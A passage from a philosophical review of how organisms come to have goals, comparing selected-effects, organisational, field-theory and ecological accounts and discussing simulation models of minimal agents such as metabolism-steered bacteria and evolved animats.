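Garson holds that a new trait's first benefit is a lucky accident and not a function, but this doesn't explain what makes it a benefit. A defender of selected effects would do better to deny that selection requires any benefit. It requires only that some things leave more copies than others. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into its gaps. Smooth bearings happen to fall in more often than rough ones, so they gradually become the majority,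 although nothing is good or bad for a ball bearing.

This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it creates a new problem. If selection among ball bearings involves no norms, it is hard to see why selection among kidneys should produce any. The definition also seems to imply that smoothness has a function. The philosopher Mark Bedau made a similar point about clay crystals, which can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and concluded that functions require something with a good of its own. Garson wants to avoid values, so he uses "normative" in a thin sense, in which a trait has a norm if it can fail to perform its function. Defenders of the organisational account can settle for a similarly thin norm, so neither side has an advantage here.

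### Leaks, panic and rocks

In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) argues that the organisational account ascribes functions to far too many things. One of several examples is Boorse's hypothetical gas leak that keeps itself going. Another is obesity, which can reinforce itself by making people less active, but nobody thinks that the function of obesity is to make people inactive.

Defenders have added conditions to exclude such cases. The biologist Gerhard Schlosser requires a system to have different ways of maintaining itself in different circumstances, which excludes a leak because it has only one. Mossio and colleagues require the system to produce distinct parts that help maintain it in different ways, which excludes candle flames.

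Garson thinks that panic disorder meets both conditions. Someone who has had a panic attack may start watching for unusual bodily sensations. If she feels lightheaded in a yoga posture, she may mistake this for a heart attack, and her fear brings on another panic attack. She may then avoid the posture and never learn that it is safe. Her vigilance, her false belief and the attacks each help to keep the disorder going in a different way, yet psychologists regard them as dysfunctions. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin adds that the activity must benefit the system, but Garson objects that he doesn't explain what a benefit is in terms that natural science could accept.

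One could count only contributions to the whole organism's survival as functions. Garson replies that this would defeat the purpose of such a general theory, whose defenders also attribute functions to parts of ecosystems. But someone who only wants to explain the goals of organisms could accept the restriction. Garson is also criticising a 2009 version of the theory, in which even flames have closure. Under Montévil and Mossio's stricter 2015 definition, panic disorder probably doesn't qualify, because a panic attack is a passing event rather than a constraint, and the brain's metabolism mostly maintains the structures involved.

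Garson's own theory has a similar problem. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do, and he thinks this kind of selection also creates functions. Critics objected that hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, yet have no functions. Garson replied that selection happens only among things that affect one another's chances of lasting. Neander then imagined a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. When Garson added that each member of a group must interact with many others, the philosopher Peter Schulte described rocks smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain. Garson accepts that this objection calls for a substantial revision of his theory.

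### Where the bacterium's rule came from

Jaeger and colleagues favour the organisational account, but they attribute the bacterium's rule for finding food to its ancestors' trial and error. They think bacteria are too simple to learn new rules and can acquire them only through natural selection. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that organisms must define their own goals. The bacterium did nothing to make sugar one of its targets, and if its ancestors had lived on something else, it would probably seek that instead.

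Selection explains why this bacterium pursues sugar, but whether sugar is good for it depends on its present metabolism. Suppose a mutation destroys its ability to digest sugar. It still swims up the sugar gradient, following an inherited rule that selection favoured because it helped the bacterium's ancestors find food. But sugar no longer helps to keep it alive.

The bacterium inherited its metabolism too, but a duplicate with no ancestors would need exactly the same things to stay alive. Inheritance explains how the bacterium came to have these needs, but they would be its own needs wherever they came from. This supports the claim that survival is an intrinsic goal, if survival counts as a goal at all, but it doesn't show that the bacterium sets its more specific goals.

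### From outside pressure to inner drive

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) combines the two accounts. Heylighen says that external forces, such as gravity or the sun's energy, drive rivers and hurricanes, and that in living things evolution has refined this external force into an internal drive to maintain, repair and reproduce themselves.

The drive gets its direction from what Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. If some animals eat any berry they find, those that eat poisonous ones die, and natural selection gradually removes their kind. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes instead spits out a bitter, poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. According to Heylighen, the simplest selector is the cell membrane, which lets in food and keeps out toxins. Selectors can be wrong, since a sweet fruit may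 be poisonous, but natural selection tends to eliminate organisms that make such mistakes systematically.

The term "internal drive" is slightly misleading, because a bacterium needs energy from outside as much as a hurricane does. Evolution has, however, moved the sorting of good options from bad ones inside the organism. This explains how an outside pressure can become part of an organism's own workings. An animal now acts on its taste whether or not anything is currently selecting for it.

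It is less clear what makes an option good. Heylighen says good things are those that help an organism keep producing itself, which is close to the organisational account. He also says organisms' values aim at fitness, meaning survival, growth and reproduction, all of which he treats as aspects of self-production. For a bacterium, reproduction and self-production mostly coincide. But a salmon's last journey helps it reproduce and ends its self-production, so it is unclear from Heylighen's account which of the two should count.

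Both sides agree that natural selection explains how organisms came to be organised as they are. Dong and Piccinini, for example, define functions in *Rethinking Functions* by their contribution to goals such as survival and reproduction, but still give selection a role in explaining traits. *Selection is Inescapable*, a defence of selected effects, allows that scientists use the word "function" for several different things, which may settle much of the argument about the word.

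The organisational and selected-effects accounts do compete over what makes an organism's present activity a success or a failure, and neither has the better answer in every case. The organisational account is more plausible about the duplicate lion, and the selected-effects account about the salmon. A duplicate salmon would be difficult for both. On the selected-effects account, its last journey would have no purpose, because it had no ancestors. On the organisational account, the journey would be a failure, unless we count the salmon's offspring as part of the same self-maintaining system.

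## Does the environment supply the goals?

The selected-effects account traces an organism's goals to the environments in which its ancestors lived. Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea look instead to the organism's current environment. According to their field theory of goals, a goal-directed thing follows a larger structure outside it, as a bacterium follows a sugar gradient. If the bacterium's direction comes from the sugar, it isn't obvious what the bacterium contributes.

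### Finding the way back

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, start from two features of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity. Persistence means returning to a path after being knocked off it, and plasticity means being able to find the path from many starting points. A thrown ball isn't persistent, because it doesn't return to its original path after a gust of wind deflects it. A bacterium in a sugar gradient is both persistent and plastic. It constantly strays, partly because its way of climbing the gradient is imperfect, but on average it moves towards more sugar, wherever it began.

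McShea and Babcock explain both features by the presence of a field. A field, in their sense, is any physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and can direct it, so it needn't be the kind physicists study. The sugar gradient is a field for the bacterium. Because the gradient is present wherever the bacterium wanders, it can always correct the bacterium's course.

*An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea, 2021) applies the same analysis to a homing torpedo that follows the sound of a ship. If a current drags the torpedo off course, it turns back towards the ship as long as it can still pick up the sound. It can also find the ship from any release point within range. The torpedo's electronics detect the sound and steer, but the information about where the ship is comes from the sound. Similarly, the bacterium swims using its receptors and flagella (the whip-like threads that propel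 it), but only the gradient contains information about where the sugar is.

Experiments on dung beetles support this distinction between mechanism and guidance. A beetle with a ball of dung needs to roll it in a straight line away from the dung pile before a rival steals it, and at night it can steer by the Milky Way. When researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles became disoriented, although their brains and legs worked as before. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, conclude that a description of a beetle's inner workings leaves out what guides it. If a beetle instead followed a fixed sequence of steps, the first stone that turned it sideways would send it the wrong way for the rest of its journey.

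### Torpedoes, bacteria and a ball in a bowl

Aristotle held that an artefact gets its end from a craftsman outside it, whereas a natural thing has a source of change inside it. Babcock and McShea reject this division. They think every goal-directed thing gets its direction from outside, as an artefact does, although the source need not be anyone's intention. A torpedo and a bacterium both get back on course through internal mechanisms that respond to a large field around them, even though engineers built only the torpedo.

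The theory also covers much simpler things, such as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released inside, and rolls back when nudged. McShea and Babcock accept that the ball is goal-directed, but only minimally, because it has no internal structure in which larger parts direct smaller ones. They reply to the charge that their concept of a field is too broad by saying that it is no broader than the concept of a mechanism. They also think it is useful to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, because researchers could then investigate how the complex kind in organisms arose from simpler, non-living kinds.

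A stricter test might exclude the ball. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, says that a purposive system would have acted differently if reaching its goal had required it. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left. A ball fails this test because a dent halfway down the bowl would stop it for good. But a bacterium can also linger at a small local peak of sugar when there is far more nearby, and it will leave only if its random tumbling happens to take it far enough. The ball and the bacterium therefore seem to differ partly in degree.

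### External to what?

Field theory can allow for goals that come from within an organism, because Babcock and McShea require only that a field be external to the thing it guides, and that thing may be a small part of the organism. In an embryo, for instance, large chemical gradients called morphogenetic fields guide cells as they move and specialise. These fields lie outside the cells but inside the embryo.

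Biologist Michael Levin's flatworm experiments suggest that electrical fields can influence which body parts an animal regrows. If researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and alter the electrical state of the remaining piece, it can grow a head at each end. When cut again, it regrows two heads, although its genes have not changed. Babcock and McShea attribute this to a lasting change in an electrical field that extends across the worm's body.

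Babcock and McShea even treat intentions as fields. Someone who wants to buy bread may get distracted by a phone call or start thinking about her car, but the desire keeps bringing her thoughts back to the bread. They therefore propose that thoughts move within a desire roughly as a charged particle moves within an electric field. They admit that neuroscientists know little about the brain structures involved, so this is more conjectural than their account of the torpedo.

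If a person's own desire counts as an external guide, field theory conflicts with intrinsic goals much less than it first appears to. Defenders of the organisational account don't claim that every part of an organism directs itself. But Babcock and McShea also make the stronger claim that natural selection guides the morphogenetic fields themselves, so the ultimate source of direction in development is ecology. They quote the biologist Leigh Van Valen: "evolution is the control of development by ecology".

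This stronger claim doesn't fit well with the rest of the theory. A morphogenetic field guides a cell by correcting it when it strays, but natural selection doesn't correct an embryo that is developing badly. The embryo may die, and later embryos may differ as a result, but at most this guides the lineage. Selection may well explain where an organism's goals came from, as the selected-effects account says, without keeping a particular organism on course.

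### Being directed and directing oneself

In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), Babcock and McShea distinguish being directed at a goal from directing oneself. They use this distinction to answer the worry that if outside fields guide organisms, organisms may not be agents, and a bacterium may have no more control over its movements than a falling stone.

Babcock and McShea imagine two swimmers moving away from a beach. A strong current is carrying one of them out to sea, though she swims against it. The other is swimming out to escape the noise of some children. Both movements are goal-directed in the theory's broad sense, but only the second swimmer is directing herself. The noise affects where she goes, but her wish for quiet controls the parts of her brain that move her muscles. In their account, a thing is an agent to the extent that fields inside it guide its behaviour. A bacterium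 is more of an agent than a stone because it has layers of internal structure and controls its own flagella. They also allow that a hurricane has some agency, since its rotation shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

The theory implies that a bacterium has more agency in plain water than in a sugar gradient. In plain water no outside field restricts it, so its internal structure has full control, and it swims aimlessly until it starves. A beetle with its eyes covered likewise has more agency than one that can see the sky. Babcock and McShea accept these implications. They think organisms do best with less than the greatest possible agency, giving up some control to their surroundings.

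This reply preserves a kind of agency, but it treats the sugar gradient too much like the current. The current carries the swimmer along whatever she does, whereas the bacterium moves itself, using its own fuel, and the sugar affects only how often it changes direction. The bacterium needs the information in the gradient to reach the sugar, so it is odd to say that the gradient reduces its control over where it goes.

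Babcock and McShea can answer that the gradient does control the bacterium in their sense, in which A controls B if changes in A reliably lead to changes in B. But by that definition a gazelle controls the cheetah chasing it, because whenever the gazelle turns, the cheetah turns. An account of agency needs to distinguish the animal that sets the direction of the chase from the animal whose goal the chase serves.

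### Towards the sugar or away from it

Defenders of the organisational account can agree that the gradient steers the bacterium, but they deny that the gradient makes sugar a target. Moreno and Mossio define such movements as ones triggered by a feature of the environment that has some relevance to the organism's self-maintenance. Babcock and McShea object that this reduces the environment to a trigger. Their criticism of the word is fair, because a gradient guides the bacterium continuously instead of just starting its movement.

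But the sugar's location doesn't determine whether an organism approaches it. Babcock and McShea themselves discuss an imaginary organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another, because a gene has switched state, although the light is the same at both stages. They reply that the organism contains two goal-directed systems, with light directing its movement and some internal field probably directing the switch. This seems right, but most of what the organisational account requires follows from it. The light provides a direction, but something in the organism determines whether it moves towards the light or away from it. Similarly, a frightened fish might flee from the same sound that attracts the torpedo.

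Engineers connected the torpedo's sensors to its rudder so that it turns towards the ship, but they could have made it turn away instead. The torpedo's own upkeep does not favour either arrangement, and the torpedo blows itself up if it succeeds. Fulda accordingly calls the goals of guided missiles derivative. Approaching sugar, by contrast, usually helps the bacterium maintain itself, including the receptors and flagella it uses to get there. Persistence and plasticity describe how the torpedo and the bacterium stay on course, but they leave out this difference.

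The organisational answer also goes too far if it says that a sugar gradient guides a cell only because the cell uses sugar to maintain itself. The mutant bacterium that can't digest sugar still swims up the gradient, and so does a bacterium that meets an imitation sugar. To be guided, a cell needs only working receptors, flagella and a suitable connection between them. Its upkeep explains why it still has these parts and whether following the gradient benefits it.

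Field theory therefore better explains how a bacterium recovers from a wrong turn and why a beetle that can't see the sky gets lost. It doesn't explain why a bacterium that follows a gradient perfectly and then starves has failed at anything. The organisational account can explain this as a failure of self-maintenance, provided one accepts self-maintenance as a norm.

### What water offers a porpoise

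So far, the organism seems to supply the goal and its surroundings seem to guide it there. Denis Walsh thinks these two roles are harder to separate. His ecological view relies on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is what the surroundings offer an animal, whether helpful or harmful.

In *The Affordance Landscape*, Walsh compares how a porpoise and a paramecium, a single-celled organism about a fifth of a millimetre long, move through water. For a porpoise, water flows easily, and a streamlined body with a powerful tail works well. For a paramecium, because it is so small, moving through water is more like moving through corn syrup would be for us. It drives itself forward like a screw by beating the bands of tiny hairs along its body. What water offers each organism therefore depends on the organism's size and shape as well as on the properties of water.

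Affordances can therefore change when the surroundings do not. Walsh gives an example from human evolution. Hands and feet develop in similar ways, so when one evolves, the other tends to change too. Rolian and colleagues proposed that selection for running gave our ancestors longer, sturdier big toes and shorter outer toes, and that their thumbs and fingers changed in the same way as a by-product. This made their hands better at gripping things precisely, so they could now use the same stones as tools.

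What something affords an organism also depends on the organism's goals. Walsh points out that nothing in a statue's surroundings is an opportunity or an obstacle for it, because the statue isn't trying to achieve anything. Jaeger and colleagues, including Walsh, combine these ideas in their view that goals, actions and affordances shape one another. Suppose a bacterium encounters sugar, which attracts it, and a toxin, which repels it, in the same place. What it does depends on how strongly it responds to each. By moving and feeding, it changes its surroundings, which affects what it can do next.

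On this view, the content of a goal depends on both the organism and its environment. A particular patch of sugar has to be there for a bacterium to pursue it, but it is something to pursue only for a creature that can detect sugar and swim. The bacterium's own organisation could still set survival as a goal, but it can't by itself determine everything the bacterium pursues in order to survive.

Walsh's definitions are circular. He defines an affordance as an opportunity or obstacle for reaching a goal, and a purposive system as one for which things can be affordances. They don't help us decide whether warm seawater is an affordance for a hurricane, because we would first need to know whether the hurricane has a goal. Walsh adds that a purposive system must have a range of possible responses and tend to produce those that favour its goals. This condition is easier to test, but we still need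 to know what the goals are.

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) sees a trade-off between the ecological and organisational views. The ecological view gives a rich account of what goals explain but risks leaving unclear which systems have them. The organisational view describes what physically makes a system purposive but offers a narrower account of what its goals can explain. For example, an amoeba hunting a paramecium and a cheetah hunting a gazelle work very differently inside, but a biologist can explain both hunts by saying that the hunter changes course to catch its prey. Listing the constraints in each organism would miss this similarity.

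Fulda proposes combining the two views. Biologists would use the ecological view to explain what organisms do, and closure of constraints to specify, without mentioning goals, what kind of physical organisation makes that behaviour possible. This seems sensible, because closure would give a way into Walsh's circle from outside. But a critic who doubts that closure gives a system any goals would also doubt that the combined view does.

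### Where does the organism end?

Everyone in this dispute has to draw a boundary between the organism and its surroundings. Skin or a cell membrane is the natural choice, but closure can extend beyond it. Aphids, for example, live on plant sap, which is poor in certain amino acids that they need and can't make. Bacteria called *Buchnera*, which live inside cells in the aphid's body, make these amino acids for it. Aphids that lose their *Buchnera* grow poorly and rarely reproduce. *Buchnera*, in turn, cannot live on its own. It has lost many of the genes that free-living bacteria have, including those for making the main fatty molecules of its membrane. It apparently gets these molecules from the aphid.

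Like the simplified bacterium that took in ready-made lipids, *Buchnera* doesn't close its loop by itself. To complete the loop, we have to follow it into the aphid:

- The aphid's enzymes make the lipids for the *Buchnera* membrane.
- That membrane holds together the *Buchnera* enzymes that make amino acids.
- The aphid's ribosomes join these amino acids into new aphid enzymes.

The enzymes, membrane and ribosomes are all constraints, so a circle of constraints runs through two organisms with separate DNA. It is harder to say whether the pair is a single system, because one could also treat the aphid as a closed system that relies on outside help, much as humans rely on vitamin B12. Under a strict reading of Montévil and Mossio's rule that a closed set must not divide into two smaller ones, the aphid and *Buchnera* might be two systems. That reading seems too strict, though, because it might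 also divide a person into one liver cell and everything else.

A mathematical approach might make such comparisons clearer. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) represents closure as a cycle in a network of processes that enable one another. The network includes constraints, which count as processes because they change over a long enough time. A biologist could draw one network for the aphid alone and another for the pair, then compare their cycles. This would show how far the dependence extends, but the biologist would still have to decide how much dependence makes two organisms count as one.

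The boundary of an ecosystem is even less clear. The canopy of a rainforest shades the ground and keeps it damp. Fungi in the damp soil break down fallen leaves and release minerals, which the trees use to grow new leaves. The canopy slows the drying of the soil without being used up, and the fungi likewise steer the decay of the leaves, so each acts as a constraint on a process that helps maintain the other. The forest seems to have at least some closure, although it has no skin, and water, seeds and animals constantly enter and leave it.

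Mossio and Bich base intrinsic goals on closure rather than on being an organism. They would therefore accept that a symbiosis or an ecosystem shown to have closure has intrinsic goals in the same way organisms do. They would even consider large systems that regulate the climate, as long as living things are among the parts.

Many people will find it hard to believe that a forest has a goal. A defender could make this claim easier to accept by denying that the forest is an agent, since López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that closure alone is not enough for agency. The forest might then have its own continued existence as a goal without being able to detect and respond to threats. But someone who already doubted that closure is enough for a goal will probably see the forest as further evidence against the idea.

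If closure is what matters, "within" has to mean "within the set of constraints that maintain one another", not simply "under the skin". McShea and Babcock recommend that anyone who calls a source of direction internal or external say which system they mean. This is good advice for defenders of the organisational account, since a cell in an aphid, the aphid itself, and the aphid together with its *Buchnera* may each have some claim to be the system that has the goal.

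Closure prevents us from making a goal internal just by drawing a larger boundary. If we counted the torpedo and the ship as one system, the sound that guides the torpedo would come from inside it. But they don't form a closed system, because they do nothing to maintain each other. A sugar gradient usually counts as external to the bacterium for the same reason, since the bacterium uses up the sugar but doesn't replace it.

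Where organisms do help maintain what they depend on, whether the environment supplies the goals depends on which system is being considered. If the damp soil around a tree influences how its roots grow, that influence comes from outside the tree but from within the forest, because the soil is part of the forest.

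## What have models of simple agents shown?

Even a small bacterium contains thousands of kinds of molecule, which makes it hard to tell how much of a goal comes from the organism and how much from its surroundings. Some researchers have therefore built models of much simpler agents. They can work out exactly what such an agent has to do to survive, and check whether that depends on the agent, its surroundings, or both.

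### When does a hungry cell have to leave?

Suppose a cell spends one unit of energy at every step, whether or not it moves, and dies when its reserve reaches zero. If the nearest food is d steps away and the cell sets out with r units, it will arrive with r − d, so it must leave while r is greater than d. Its viability region, the set of states from which it can still survive, contains every combination of r and d where r > d.

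If the cell has 10 units and the food is 6 steps away, it can wait for three steps, leave with 7 units, and still arrive with 1. If it waits for a fourth step, it will leave with 6 units and run out just as it reaches the food.

This deadline depends on both the cell and its surroundings. If the food is two steps further away, the cell has to leave two steps earlier. The cell also has to leave earlier if a mutation makes it spend two units per step, because it then needs more than 12 units to cover the same 6 steps. So the standard for when to leave depends on where the food is, even though the need for food comes from the cell.

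The deadline exists even if nothing in the cell tracks r and d. But we have only assumed that the cell dies at zero. A better model would explain where that limit comes from.

### A limit that comes from the chemistry

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, let the limit follow from a very simple metabolism. One quantity, A, stands for all the molecules that make up the metabolism, and another, F, stands for all the food and energy it needs. A turns F into more A, the same reaction can run backwards, and A also decays. With the reaction rates they chose, the amount of A changes at this rate:

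½FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The first term is production, the second is the reverse reaction and the third is decay. If F stays at 1.4, a metabolism that starts with less than about 1.76 of A dies out, because there is too little A to replace what decays. One that starts with more settles at about 7.57. If F stays below about 1.1, the metabolism dies out however much A it starts with. Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reaction rates, and the limit of 1.76 follows from those rates and the food supply.

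They call a state "viable" if the cell will stay alive without any change in its surroundings, and "precarious" if it is alive but will die unless its food supply improves. Some precarious states are "adaptive", because the cell's own behaviour can still save it, and the others are "futile". The hungry cell with 10 units is in an adaptive state when food is 6 steps away, and in a futile one when food is 12 steps away. The viability region defined above covers both viable and adaptive states. They also describe "terminal" states, in which the cell will die however its surroundings change, for example because its membrane lets in food too slowly to rebuild the metabolism in time.

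For each precarious state, Barandiaran and Egbert then work out the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to safety in time. A cell with little A needs a larger increase than one with plenty, because it has less time to recover. They call the set of these requirements the "normative field". It gives a norm that comes in degrees, which Di Paolo had found missing from the original theory of self-production.

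In *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, Barandiaran (2025) applies the idea to organs. A body needs its blood pumped at a certain pace, so a heart that pumps too slowly is doing the right thing but not enough of it. He calls such a heart "subfunctional" and reserves "malfunctional" for a part whose activity does not push the body in the required direction at all.

### Establishing a norm and following it

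Barandiaran and Egbert borrow the philosopher Georges Canguilhem's distinction between establishing a norm and following one. In their model, the metabolism establishes the norm, because its reactions determine how much more food the cell needs. The cell follows the norm if its behaviour tends to change its food supply in the required direction.

To study this, they gave the cell a body that swims and tumbles like a bacterium, and placed three such cells at different distances from the richest food. One swam towards the food but got there too slowly and died. Another turned the wrong way and later left the safe region for a while, but survived. Whether an organism is acting well is therefore a separate question from whether it survives, since a cell can follow the norm and still die, or break it for a while and live.

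The model does not show that dying is a failure, though. A large ice sheet also has a tipping point, beyond which it may go on melting even if the climate stops warming. We could calculate the smallest drop in temperature that would save it, but nobody would say that an ice sheet that melted had broken a norm. Barandiaran and Egbert get from a tipping point to a norm by relying on an idea they trace to Kant, that a thing's norms come from what makes its existence possible. Mossio and Bich take much the same step in their argument. Unless we accept this step, the model describes only a cell's chemistry, not how well the cell is doing.

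Barandiaran and Egbert also identify a weakness in their model cell. It swims in response to the food around it, not the state of its metabolism, which works only because more food is always better in the model. The metabolism sets a norm and the swimming follows it, but the two do not affect each other as one would expect if the cell were following its own norm. Barandiaran and Egbert doubt whether a system that follows its norms so blindly is really an agent.

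### Bacteria that their metabolism steers

In a model they had published earlier with Di Paolo, the metabolism controls the steering. Since the biologist Julius Adler's experiments in the 1960s, most researchers had assumed that bacteria steer independently of their metabolism. Adler found that *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food and ignores others that it can. The bacterium that starves while swimming towards an imitation sugar is an example of the first behaviour.

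*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) simulates bacteria that have no food sensors. Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from chemicals. Each bacterium takes in an energy source and a raw material, and a catalyst inside it uses them to make more of itself. The catalyst decays, so the metabolism runs down unless the bacterium keeps taking in both. The more catalyst a bacterium contains, the more likely it is to tumble and face a random new direction. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles more or less on the spot, while a hungry one keeps swimming until it reaches a place where its metabolism speeds up.

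In each run, the researchers spread 100 bacteria evenly over a square. They then compared what the bacteria did in different surroundings:

| Surroundings | What the bacteria did |
|---|---|
| Food concentrated in one place | They gathered there |
| The same food, plus another usable food spread evenly everywhere | They no longer gathered, because they were well fed wherever they were |
| Two foods in different corners, and then a chemical that stops the bacteria from using one of them | They gathered around both foods, and then left the one they could no longer use |
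| Food everywhere, and then a poison concentrated in one place | They moved away from the poison |

The third comparison is the most telling because the food stayed where it was and the only change was that the bacteria couldn't use it. A bacterium steered by sugar receptors would have stayed, like the mutant that swims up a sugar gradient even though it can no longer digest sugar. The simulated bacteria left because their metabolism slowed down.

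In a further experiment, the bacteria could use the food on the right of the square only if they had first picked up another chemical from a strip on the left. Those that had wandered through the strip later gathered around the food, but it did not attract the others. Whether the food attracted a bacterium depended on its own past as well as its surroundings. In the last experiment, the energy source became richer in one direction and the raw material in another, and one patch contained poison. The bacteria gathered where the combination allowed their metabolism to run well, not where either supply was richest.

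Because the bacteria respond to the state of their metabolism, they can also respond suitably to chemicals that neither they nor their ancestors have met. For example, they can't detect the poison directly, but they avoid it because it slows their metabolism. Egbert and colleagues also imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. Bacteria of this kind would approach the mixture and avoid either chemical alone, whereas bacteria that steer by sensors would have to evolve special machinery to do so. In the follow-up paper *Behavioral metabolution*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo describe the metabolism's response to a newly met compound as an evaluation made on the spot.

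The simulated bacteria have no evolutionary history, so on the selected-effects account their tumbling has no function. Yet something in each bacterium distinguishes surroundings that help maintain it from those that don't, and this affects where it goes.

The metabolism only partly determines the steering, because the researchers chose to make more catalyst cause more tumbling. If they had made the opposite connection, well-fed bacteria would have swum away from food and starving ones would have stayed put, even with the same metabolism and needs. In real bacteria, natural selection presumably favoured the helpful connection. So the metabolism can signal how well the bacterium is doing, but it doesn't explain why the bacterium uses that signal to its own benefit.

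Survival is also easier in the model than in reality, because the bacteria never use up the food around them and swimming takes no energy. Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates by hand, partly to produce the behaviour they were interested in, and they say someone still needs to check how much the results depend on those choices. They present the model as a proof that this kind of steering is possible, not as a description of how any particular bacterium works.

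Some evidence suggests that real bacteria do something similar. *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its foods if it can't use them. If researchers block its ability to use one food, it loses its attraction only to that food. Even *E. coli* can still perform a kind of chemotaxis after losing most of its usual signalling proteins. Egbert and colleagues suggest that fumarate, a product of its metabolism that acts directly on the motor of its flagella, might play the same role as the catalyst in their model.

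Steering by metabolism alone has drawbacks too. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial chemotaxis*, compared simple bacteria that respond only to their surroundings with ones that respond only to their metabolism, and found that both were limited in what they could do to prolong their survival. Egbert also showed that a basic switching mechanism was enough to combine the two behaviours effectively. This fits the hungry cell, which needs to respond to both its reserve and its distance from food to leave in time.

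### What is information worth to a cell?

Most organisms use information about their surroundings. Physicists can measure how closely two things are correlated, but the correlation may be of no use to either thing. For example, a rock's temperature is correlated with the weather, but the rock doesn't use this information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure how much a system's information helps to keep it in existence. Their method has four steps:

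1. Choose a measure of how well the system is maintaining itself, called its viability, V. One option is the probability that the system is still in a state in which it can maintain itself.
2. Let the system run for a certain time in its normal surroundings and record V.
3. Start again, but scramble the link between the system's internal state and its surroundings. Each internal state and each state of the surroundings is as common as before, but one no longer tells us anything about the other.
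4. Let the scrambled system run for the same time and compare the two results.

The value of the information is the difference:

ΔV = V(normal) − V(scrambled)

Suppose food is equally likely to be on a cell's left or its right, and the cell has time to try only one side. It survives with probability 0.9 if it finds the food and 0.1 if it doesn't. In the normal case, the cell's internal state matches the location of the food, so the cell always finds it and V is 0.9. After scrambling, the cell still goes left or right as often as before, but it finds the food only half the time. Its chance of survival is then ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, so the information is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

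The value of information can also be negative. A mutant that detects the food and always swims the other way survives with probability 0.1, and scrambling would raise this to 0.5. Its information is therefore worth −0.4. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that information can mislead a system in this way, without having to assume that the system has beliefs.

They also want to know how much of a system's information is useful. If the cell knew which side the food was on and also had 1,000 bits of information that made no difference to its survival, only one of its 1,001 bits would be meaningful. To find the meaningful part, they scramble as much of the information as they can without changing V. In one of their simulations, food is in one of five places in a row and the agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. This takes about 2.32 bits, but only about 1.37 of them matter. The agent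 can eat straight away if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it gains nothing from telling them apart.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert think hurricanes would score low on this measure. If we moved a hurricane to another stretch of sea with equally warm water and cool air, it would last about as long. Birds that store food would score high, because a bird moved to an unfamiliar forest couldn't find its stores and would be more likely to starve. The measure therefore separates birds from hurricanes, even though its definition doesn't depend on the concepts of life, minds or evolution.

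By this measure, the sound of a ship has negative value for a homing torpedo, even though it helps the torpedo reach its target. A torpedo that follows the sound destroys itself sooner than one whose information is scrambled, which would usually miss. This agrees with the claim that the torpedo's goal is not its own.

Other results fit the organisational account less well, because the measure shows how much a system's survival depends on information, not whether the system maintains itself. An autopilot would score high, because an aircraft with scrambled instruments is likely to crash and destroy the autopilot too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of meaningful information, which would make the autopilot to some degree an agent even though it does not produce or repair its own parts. A cell with a complex metabolism but no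 way of sensing its surroundings would score close to zero, although it would maintain itself much better than an autopilot.

The choice of V matters as well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use low entropy, roughly the degree to which a system keeps to a small range of its possible states. This is useful because it applies to anything from a rock to a galaxy. But a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a human who turned into a rhinoceros would not necessarily lose any viability. They acknowledge that the scientist, not the system, chooses V, but argue that nearly any goal requires a system to continue existing and that it may one day be possible to derive V from the system's own dynamics. Until then, their measure assumes that continued existence is the right standard, so it does not independently support that view.

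### Two controllers with the same score

Albantakis (2017) argues in *A Tale of Two Animats* that two systems can behave equally well without having the same goals, depending on how they work inside.

She and her colleagues simulated the evolution of small artificial animals, or "animats", in a world where blocks fall one at a time. An animat scores by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide. Its controller has up to two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, each either on or off. The controllers began with no connections. In each generation, the program copied animats according to their scores and introduced random mutations. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 separate populations had produced animats with a perfect score.

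In some of the 13, signals passed only one way, from the sensors through the middle elements to the motors. In six, some elements also fed signals back to each other. Albantakis compares a controller of each kind. Both do the task perfectly, but she thinks only the one with feedback contains a genuine unit, made up of two middle elements that influence each other. She describes the other as a cascade of switches, around which an observer could draw a boundary anywhere. If a goal has to belong to something, then in her view the one-way controller contains nothing it could belong to.

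Her conclusion rests on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. The theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly the information that a system's parts carry about each other's past and future states. It counts only the information that would be lost if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. Φ is zero when signals pass only one way. The theory is disputed, partly because it gives high values of Φ to large, regular grids of simple switches that do nothing intelligent. Someone who rejects it can agree that only one of the controllers has feedback but need not accept that only that one is a real unit.

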